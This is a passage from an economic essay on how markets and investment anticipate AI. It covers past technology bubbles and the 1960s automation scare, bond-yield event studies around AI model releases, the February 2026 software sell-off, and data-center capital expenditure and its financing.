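The case is weaker for fiber. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) writes that he got the impression from people in the industry that much of the fiber laid around 2000 never carried traffic, because better fiber came on the market. At least some companies ran new fiber through the empty conduits. A railway cutting or a conduit keeps its value as the technology improves, but the equipment inside may not, and the chips in AI data centers may lose value in the same way. Customers also had to wait for lower prices. Telephone charges rose by 14% between 1998 and 2001, during the glut.

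The losses also fell on people who could not afford them. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into railway shares, and in 1849 she wrote that very many people had almost lost their "daily bread". The sisters were not typical investors, since Campbell and Turner (2012) found in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* that few investors were naive. But installments due on shares that had lost most of their value could still ruin an experienced investor.

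Workers lost too. Nortel, one of the largest makers of network equipment, announced 49,000 layoffs in 2001, about half of its workforce. How much society lost by employing people in these booms depends on what they would otherwise have been doing. In 1847 about twice as many men were building railways as were in the British Army. Britain had recently come out of a deep depression, so many of them might otherwise have been unemployed. Some historians have suggested that railway wages prevented a revolution in Britain in 1848. In the late 1990s American unemployment was close to 4%, and engineers who designed surplus network equipment could have done other useful work.

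Debt causes the most serious harm to bystanders. Shareholders bear most of their own losses, but lenders that lose money may stop lending to sound businesses too. American railroads borrowed heavily before the crash of 1873, and a depression followed. Ahamed regards that crash as the most worrying precedent for the AI boom. British railways in the 1840s relied more on shareholders, but the installments shareholders paid on their shares drained cash from the rest of the economy. That drain and a bad harvest contributed to the financial crisis that struck banks and merchants in 1847.

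A boom that leaves a useful network counts as a preparatory response only if users gain more from having the network early than investors, workers and borrowers lose. Nobody has done that calculation convincingly for railways or fiber. The argument for bubbles is strongest when the assets last for decades, shareholders rather than lenders pay for them, and many workers are idle.

### The American automation scare of the 1960s

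People can also prepare for a technology by trying to protect those it may harm. In the early 1960s, as computers began to run assembly lines and do clerical work, an "automation panic", as McGee calls it in *Confronting Automation*, spread through the press and the public. President Kennedy proposed retraining hundreds of thousands of workers. In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum on automation, nuclear weapons and civil rights. Its signers included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the trade union leader Ralph Helstein, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*.

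The memorandum argued that computers and automatic machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor. Most people get their income from jobs, so they would be unable to buy what the machines made. The signers therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right" (quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*). They also proposed public works, housing and education to ease the transition.

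In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Unemployment fell from about 5.0% at that time to 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), accepted that productivity was growing faster than before the Second World War, but found no sign that machines were about to make human labor unnecessary. It blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand for goods and services. It argued that technology affected which workers lost their jobs, but that the overall number of people out of work depended on government policy. It still recommended a minimum family income, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and more free education.

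The number of Americans with jobs grew from about 69 million in 1964 to 78 million in 1969, and unemployment fell to about 3.5%. This supports the commission's diagnosis but isn't a clean test of it, because a large tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War both raised demand, and the war took young men out of the civilian workforce. The memorandum was clearly wrong about the following few years. But machines in the 1960s could do only some kinds of work, so the decade doesn't show what would happen if they could do nearly all of it.

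Congress never adopted a guaranteed income. President Nixon's version passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. Jobs were plentiful, so the argument based on automation was no longer urgent, although a minimum income would also have helped people who were poor for other reasons. Retraining was a safer response to an uncertain forecast because workers could use new skills whether or not machines took their old jobs. The commission also cost little, and its conclusions helped distinguish a shortage of demand from a shortage of work.

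### Technologies that disappointed

Railways and the internet are misleading examples of how often early investment benefits society, because we remember them for having succeeded. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten new technologies, and only two leave behind networks, each worth $30 billion to later users. The investors have spent $100 billion to produce $60 billion of benefits, but someone who studies only the successes will count just $20 billion of that spending.

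Two episodes of heavy investment left little for later users. In the 1820s, British investors put £43 million, slightly more than 10% of GDP, mainly into Latin American mines and government loans. Odlyzko reports that by the 1840s the public regarded this as an almost complete loss. In the 1970s, utilities in the American Northwest that expected rapid growth in electricity demand began five nuclear plants and finished only one. Their joint agency defaulted in 1983 on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the abandoned plants.

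Even a successful technology can attract wasteful investment. The British railway boom of the 1830s was profitable, and the boom of the 1840s ruined shareholders but left a very useful network. By the 1860s railways were known to work, but according to Odlyzko, another boom that decade brought ruin and an inefficient expansion of the network.

A list of past scares about job losses makes the next warning look less credible than it is, because the list leaves out warnings that came true. We call the automation fears of the 1960s a scare because mass unemployment did not follow. English handloom weavers also feared machines in the early nineteenth century, but power looms did destroy their trade, so we don't call their fear a scare.

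## What stock and bond prices reveal

Investors lose money when they trade on a wrong forecast, so market prices may be a better guide than surveys to what people really expect from AI. Economists mainly study these expectations with event studies, which compare prices just before and just after an announcement. Releases of new AI models are convenient for this because their dates are public and the news is mostly about technology.

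### Government bonds and new AI models

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because a bond pays a fixed sum, so its price changes mainly when investors change how much they value having money in the future. A share price also changes when investors expect different profits.

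Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

The fall could be a coincidence, since there are only thirty dates and bond prices respond to a lot of other news, so Andrews and Farboodi ran two tests. In a permutation test, they replaced the real dates with random trading days from the same years 5,000 times and checked how often the random dates gave an equally large change. This test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is random, but a company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates and shifting the whole series of yields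 forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. It needs a long stretch of data after each release, so it leaves out releases after July 7, 2025.

They also sorted the releases by whether each seemed to be good news about AI progress. The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier in the weeks around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities at once. Economists usually look for a value below 0.05.

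| Releases | Test | 15 trading days on each side | 30 trading days on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fall in yields around the 17 faster-progress releases is therefore unlikely to be chance, at least over the shorter period. The evidence that yields stay low for six weeks is weaker, because more unrelated news arrives in a longer period. Larger changes in the forecast also tended to come with larger changes in yields. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the correlation between the two was 0.61 over the shorter period, but only 0.22 over the longer one.

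Yields usually started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news leaks out, since some outsiders get early access. METR, for instance, received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But a week of early access doesn't explain a decline that began two or three weeks ahead, so either rumors spread earlier or something else was moving yields.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI and Anthropic both released models, may have distorted the estimates. Removing any single date left the estimates similar, but removing certain groups of two or three dates made them statistically insignificant. For long-term bonds, the result for the faster-progress releases also held when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

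The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used only 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, by five companies including China's DeepSeek, and reported the median change over 15 trading days on each side of a release. The new version leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample and adds releases from 2025, which account for 16 of the 30 dates. Releases now come so close together that the periods around them can overlap. The economists use a regression to divide the change on a shared day among the releases, which works only if their effects add up. They now infer a change in investors' beliefs from each release that is about half as large as before, and they give more space to explanations that don't involve pessimism about growth.

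### Why falling yields are a puzzle

According to the basic interest-rate formula, news of faster AI progress should push yields up, whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. If the formula is right, yields fell around AI model releases because investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.47 points, which is most of the usual US growth rate. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast faster growth when told to assume rapid AI progress, though investors might instead expect AI to leave people poorer.

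An extreme outcome means either human extinction or unlimited abundance. Money would be useless in both cases, so expecting either one would affect bond prices in the same way. To explain the movement in bond prices, the average release would have had to lower the yearly probability of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total. Investors would then have started with a probability of at least 2.93% a year, or roughly one in four over a decade. It is also unclear why investors would find a release reassuring when forecasters took it as a sign that general AI was closer.

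Another test suggests that this is not the only explanation. If an event made money useless, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one maturing on the same day would both become worthless, so a change in the event's probability should change both prices by the same proportion. But at maturities of nine years and longer, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones. The difference is statistically marginal at nine years and clearer for longer bonds.

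### Who gains from AI, and who buys the bonds

Yields could also fall while investors became more optimistic about total growth, if some people received the gains and others bought the bonds. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, Maresca models workers who save because they fear for their wages. The model predicts a small fall in yields at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI quickly. That prediction fits a fall of a few basis points better than a fall of 10 basis points at each of 30 releases.

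In Caballero's explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi summarize, wealthy households save much of their gains from AI, and this keeps interest rates low. Low rates then help support high share prices and more investment in AI. Everyone's consumption might still rise in this explanation. But if news of the releases had made shareholders richer, we would expect the S&P 500 and shares in the chip designer Nvidia to have risen around those dates, and neither clearly did. Owners of private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have gained without any effect on the S&P 500.

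Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending, on items such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue more than spending, leaving more money to repay lenders, who may then accept a lower yield.

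The researchers calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors took full account of it, although they give 101 elsewhere in the same article. They found that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 AI model releases. If 70 is right, the average release needed to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 percentage points to produce that drop, which is easier to believe than a 0.049-point fall in expected growth.

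The fiscal explanation also has problems. Investors can buy insurance against an American government default, and its price should fall if the debt becomes safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year Treasury yields did fall. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the faster-progress releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened, but it did not. The comparison with corporate bonds is less decisive because AI news may also change the risk of lending to companies.

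Kung and colleagues add that bondholders benefit only if Congress keeps the extra revenue. Congress responded to the surpluses of the late 1990s by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell when progress seemed faster but didn't rise when it seemed slower. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases weren't really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, because by the fall of 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

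### Open and closed models

The companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can download and adapt it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones. Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by roughly 10 around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

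This makes the total effect of AI news on yields much smaller and removes part of the puzzle. It also suggests that investors were responding to more than the technology, because the technology is similar in open and closed models. Open models may spread the gains more widely, because more companies can use them cheaply and developers find it harder to charge high prices. If people expect broad gains, they have less reason to save, and yields rise. If they expect the owners of a few closed models to collect most of the gains, both Maresca's frightened workers and Caballero's wealthy shareholders save more, and yields fall. The difference between open and closed models is harder to explain by government debt becoming safer, since an open model that raises productivity should raise tax revenue too.

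The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of Björkegren's tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Open models also tend to be further behind the best available, and many are Chinese, but neither performance nor country of origin explained much of the difference. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. The two samples differ, and each has so few releases that both splits may be fragile.

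More releases will help, but other kinds of data would do more to separate the explanations:

| Explanation of falling yields | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | Professional forecasters cut their long-run growth forecasts after releases |
| Lower chance of extreme outcomes | Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity gain equally |
| Workers save out of fear (Maresca) | Households without shares save more and choose safe assets |
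| Wealthy households save their gains (Caballero) | Shareholders get richer and buy more bonds |
| Safer government debt (Kung and colleagues) | Default insurance gets cheaper, and yields fall less in countries with little public debt |

### Why yields still rose in 2026

In May 2026, yields on thirty-year Treasury bonds reached their highest level since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts partly blamed borrowing to fund AI, along with inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. By early June, technology companies such as Meta and Oracle had raised $250 billion in debt that year. Much AI financing takes the form of long-term bonds (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, 2026), and the investors who buy them might otherwise have bought Treasuries.

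This effect may have limits. It is strongest when investors regard Treasuries and technology companies' bonds as close substitutes, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Since the fall of 2025, investors have demanded a larger yield premium over Treasuries on many large technology companies' bonds, so the two have become less alike.

AI can lower yields when a model comes out and raise them when a company borrows to build a data center. Heavy borrowing and inflation would raise yields even if nobody expected explosive growth, so high yields in 2026 are not evidence that investors have come to expect it. Event studies avoid part of this problem by covering only the weeks around an announcement.

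### Companies whose workers AI could help or replace

Share prices are more informative than bonds about individual companies. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how much of the staff's work at each American company could be affected by generative AI. They rated tasks, used the ratings to score occupations, and used those scores to score companies. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in high-scoring companies returned 0.4% a day more than shares in low-scoring ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) gives the total difference as about 5% and reports similar results from its own event study.

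Companies had hardly begun to use ChatGPT in its first weeks, so most of this gain must have come from anticipation. Investors seem to have expected that AI would make staff more productive or cheaper to replace, and that shareholders would keep much of the benefit. The gain was larger for companies that owned useful data.

Later evidence suggests that share prices do contain information about hiring. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each company's shares tended to rise in weeks when the use of AI agents grew quickly. Their usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. Companies whose shares were one standard deviation more sensitive to this growth had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. Around the release of Claude Code 2.0, an Anthropic coding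 agent, in September 2025, the difference was 4.73%. Investors may have foreseen which companies would need fewer new staff or noticed which ones were already using agents, and we can't distinguish these explanations from share prices alone.

### AI shares as insurance

A high price for AI shares could reflect fear as well as optimism. In Chen's model, investors buy the shares as protection against a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, such a leap raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical investor's consumption by 25%. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends grow by only a fifth.

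The investor would receive this money when they needed it most. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to someone after they lose a quarter of their consumption. A 1% chance of such a leap in each period is enough to make the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly double that of other shares. A higher risk of extinction narrows the gap, because AI shares are useless as insurance if nobody survives.

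As evidence, Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen much faster than the S&P 500, especially since 2023. Ordinary optimism about profits would explain this equally well. If insurance is an important motive for buying AI shares, the shares should do well on days with bad news about workers' incomes, and investors should accept lower average returns for holding them. Even if Chen is right, this insurance mainly protects people who already have money to invest, since workers without savings can't buy it.

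### The software sell-off of February 2026

By early 2026, investors were asking which companies AI would put out of business. Green, Li and Papanikolaou (cited in Borri et al.) found that the stocks of companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of plugins for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In mid-February, Fortune (2026) described a $1 trillion shock to the stock market over what AI might do to software companies.

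Fortune (2026) reported that investors feared customers would use AI to do what they now pay companies such as Salesforce and Atlassian for. But the analyst Dan Ives called the sell-off in software stocks a "generational opportunity" to buy good companies cheaply. They disagreed about whether AI would replace existing software or make it more useful, which no one could tell from the companies' current sales.

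On Sunday, February 22, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay that extended the fear to the whole economy. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028. In the preface, Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction." In the scenario, AI exceeds all expectations, American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

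The trouble starts with software companies, whose customers demand discounts once they find they can build their own programs with AI. These customers also cut staff, and because software companies charge per user, a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce cancels 15% of its licenses. The software companies then cut their own staff and spend the savings on AI.

Other businesses depend on customers who lack the time or patience to look for a better deal. In the scenario, AI agents compare every delivery service and avoid the 2–3% fees on card payments, which hurts companies such as DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express. Office workers who lose their jobs take lower-paid ones and spend less. Companies that sell to them respond by replacing more staff with AI, and lenders start to doubt whether even borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages. Citrini Research also imagines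 the yield on ten-year government bonds falling from 4.3% to 3.2% as investors foresee weaker consumption, which fits the pessimistic reading of Andrews and Farboodi's results but on a much larger scale.

### What happened on February 23

The essay had been public since Sunday, but the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged on Monday and rose briefly, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026). Software shares then fell on fears about AI, which spread to financial companies. The Dow Jones index closed at its low for the day, down more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose, TheStreet Pro reported. Software, payment and delivery companies fell sharply, including DoorDash and American Express, which Citrini Research had named. Retailers, drug companies and Apple did comparatively well.

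Other news also pushed prices down. A separate TheStreet Pro article noted that financial media spent much of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, but it put more weight on AI. The pattern of losses supports that judgment, because retailers import many of the goods they sell, so a tariff dispute should have hurt them more than a delivery app or a card company. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

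*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of the three trading days around February 24, including the 23rd. After adjusting for the market, shares in eight companies that sell older kinds of software and services hardly changed on average, while shares in sixteen financial companies that depend on such systems did worse. This fits a wider fear about financial companies better than a fear only that AI would replace old software, which should have hurt the sellers most. But the sample is tiny, and a three-day window is too long to isolate the effect of one essay.

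Later that week the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The essay is vulnerable on that point. In one of its examples, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The workers lose $30 million, but the money doesn't disappear. AI suppliers receive $15 million of it, and the other $15 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices.

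Total spending falls only if these people spend or invest less of the money than the workers did. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of it and the new recipients spend or invest 60%. Spending then falls by $9 million, not by the full $27 million the workers used to spend. The central bank could offset some of that fall by cutting interest rates, and the government could offset some by supporting people who lose their jobs. A collapse like the one in the essay is possible, but Citrini Research makes it look more automatic than it is, because it requires very fast job losses, owners who leave much of their new income idle, and a weak response from the authorities.

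The low unemployment rate of late 2026 does not refute the scenario either, because in the essay mass unemployment comes only later.

### How much one day's fall can show

The stock market as a whole recovered, and by early June Reuters was describing a record surge driven by AI. But gains at the companies that build AI can lift an index while software shares stay low, so the surge doesn't show whether software companies recovered. To find out whether investors had overreacted, we would have to follow the companies that fell on February 23 and compare them with similar companies that Citrini Research had not mentioned.

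The fall is good evidence that some investors were acting on expectations, because the essay contained no new measurements of what AI could do and none of the events it described for 2027 and 2028 had happened. The essay could still have led sensible investors to consider a risk they had neglected. Others may not have believed it but sold because they expected everyone else to sell. Both are anticipation effects, but only the first is evidence of what investors think AI will do.

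The size of a fall in prices measures how much investors' beliefs changed that day, not how likely they thought the scenario was. If they came to believe that a 38% loss was three percentage points more likely, the index should have dropped by about 1%, even if they still thought the loss unlikely. Investors who had already given the scenario a high probability would have had little reason to sell on Monday.

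Falling share prices can also help bring about what investors fear. In the essay, companies whose shares have lost 40–60% of their value cut staff to pay for AI because their boards demand a response. A real software company that investors have given up on faces similar pressure, even if its customers are still renewing their contracts, and will find it harder to raise money or attract staff with shares. But falling prices can also reduce losses if lenders treat them as an early warning and ask for more collateral on new loans to software companies while those companies can still provide it.

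## Investment in data centers, chips and power

Capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, commits a company to a forecast more firmly than buying shares commits an investor. An investor who loses faith in AI can sell shares in minutes, but a company can't undo the construction of a data center if the customers never come. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects capital expenditure figures for the five largest American builders: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

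| Year | Capital expenditure | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts and company statements. The percentages are approximate, because the companies also build abroad and some of the money goes to Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Still, telecom investment in the late 1990s peaked at only about 1.5% of GDP.

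Spending has since run slightly ahead of the 2026 forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter for the four largest builders, excluding Oracle, up 84% from a year earlier. The four plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Oracle's forecast of $65 billion would bring the total to roughly $800 billion.

### How much the spending adds to growth

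GDP measures what a country produces. When Amazon buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and cancel out, so GDP doesn't change. Estimates that don't subtract imports therefore overstate AI's contribution. The technology news site Gizmodo cites widely different estimates for 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that 92% of the growth between January and June came from investment in software and all kinds of information-processing equipment, while Goldman Sachs' chief economist put AI's contribution at "basically zero".

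*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, adds up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for imports. On this measure, AI investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, finds a similar share for the year to the second quarter, 36% after subtracting imports. Before subtracting them, the share is 44% to 50%, depending on the definition.

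Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that imports rose fast enough in the third quarter to roughly cancel out investment in computers and software. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs Americans. Some companies may also have imported early to avoid a tariff. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) links the surge to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, due to start on December 4. Imports moved forward for that reason would reflect expectations about the tariff rather than about AI.

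### Inferring beliefs from spending

Wachter and Wachter use the investment figures to infer what the companies must believe. A profit-maximizing company keeps building until it expects the last data center to earn just enough to cover its cost. They assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return, so an extra $100 of equipment has to earn $40 a year. In their model, the amount of AI equipment companies want rises in proportion to its productivity.

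In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Suppose that productivity had risen by a factor m. The companies would replace $155 billion of worn-out capital, expand the stock from $620 billion to 620 × m, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

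2,452 = 155 + 620 × (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

The solution is m ≈ 2.7, which multiplies only the AI sector's output. That sector produced about 3% of American output before the boom, so the increase adds about 5% to GDP.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI's share of output |
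|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% |

Only the first row is based on the companies' spending. Wachter and Wachter gave each later jump a 50% chance because that represents the greatest uncertainty, and they assumed that later jumps would be the same size as the first. The average across the three cases is about 26 points, but more than half of that comes from the case with two further jumps. Someone who gave each later jump a 20% chance could accept the whole analysis of investment and still expect much less growth.

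The calculation also treats the spending as a response to a productivity gain that has already happened, so it does not measure anticipation. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that if companies are also building for later gains, the first jump must have been smaller. The effect of anticipation could be large. In their model, when the chance of another jump within a year rises from almost nothing to 50%, the capital companies want rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, even though their equipment is no more productive.

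### Whether the companies judge correctly

All this assumes that the companies are mostly not wasting their money. Managers can be too optimistic together, as telecom companies were in the 1990s, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this. Companies in a race can also build too much even if each is only a little overconfident. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and only one can win it. Each has a 20% chance but believes it has 30%, so each is willing to spend $30 billion, and together they spend $150 billion.

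To see how much rivalry might matter, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each of the five companies as if it were building only for itself. The implied rise in productivity ranged from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle, so the result does not depend on one reckless company. But all five could still be building for the same customers, which a company-by-company calculation can't detect.

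The figure of 2.7 also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Wachter and Wachter assume that servers have a useful life of four years, but Alphabet uses six in its accounts, which would lower the figure to 2.3. The calculation also leaves out inflation, which is another reason to think that 2.7 is too high. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Some of the extra money therefore buys the same equipment at a higher price.

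Other errors go the opposite way. Part of the $155 billion spent in 2022 went to warehouses and offices, so the companies started with less AI capital than the formula assumes and have expanded it by more. Cautious managers may also be building less than they believe would be profitable.

The estimate is more useful as a break-even point than as a forecast. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter says the companies' earnings would have to grow by roughly as much as their productivity to justify the investment. She adds that a single listed company fairly often triples its productivity, but many large ones rarely do so together.

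### Customers who are waiting and customers who may come

A data center serves present demand if it would pay for itself with today's customers, prices and models. Much of the recent building appears to meet this test. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that companies were using existing data centers heavily and could expect new ones to pay for themselves quickly. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries from suppliers, not a lack of customers.

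A busy data center may be training a lab's next model rather than serving present demand. Training can use as many chips as answering customers' questions, but the lab will get its money back only if the new model sells. To measure present demand, we would need to know how much computing power goes to training and how much to paying customers.

Some of the spending will clearly pay off only if AI gets better or cheaper. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, but that the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse can become profitable only if Meta achieves this and sales also grow. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double it in two years.

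Contracts make future demand look more certain than it is. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use large quantities of its chips. Whether the two labs can pay depends on their own future sales. Their combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year in July. That is substantial present demand, but only about an eighth of what the five builders, which also have many other customers, plan to spend in 2026.

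How far ahead a company has to predict demand also depends on what it buys. If a chip earns back its price in two years, the company needs customers only for those two years. About 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Some of this will pay for energy and for equipment that Alphabet sells to others, but a commitment of that size makes sense only if demand keeps growing.

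### Debt, shares and circular deals

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after its running costs and capital expenditure. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

The companies make up the difference partly by borrowing. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts the companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, counting existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates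 Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports. This figure measures what the companies may have to pay, not what they or their lenders may lose, since most of the money will buy buildings, chips and electricity.

The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's computers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab uses the money to rent the company's data centers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, which seems to justify building another data center, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The deal can be sensible if the lab later finds outside customers, but if it doesn't, the cloud company loses both its investment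 and a data center customer.

Other deals make it harder to see who carries the risk. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will start renting them in 2028 and 2029, so much of the cost may never appear in Meta's capital expenditure. If demand is lower than expected, the other owners' losses will depend on how long Meta has committed to paying rent.

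Shares spread losses more safely than debt. Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026, gave it money it never has to repay, so it could survive a bad year that might bankrupt a lab that had borrowed the same amount. But money from shareholders also lets a lab sign larger contracts with cloud companies, which may borrow to fulfill them. If the lab can't pay, the cloud companies' lenders can lose money even though the lab borrowed little.

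### What other buyers pay

AI companies compete with everyone else for memory chips, and a shortage makes new computers more expensive for schools and hospitals. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and most of the faster memory that AI chips need. Soto and colleagues recommend watching South Korean export prices for early signs of a shortage.

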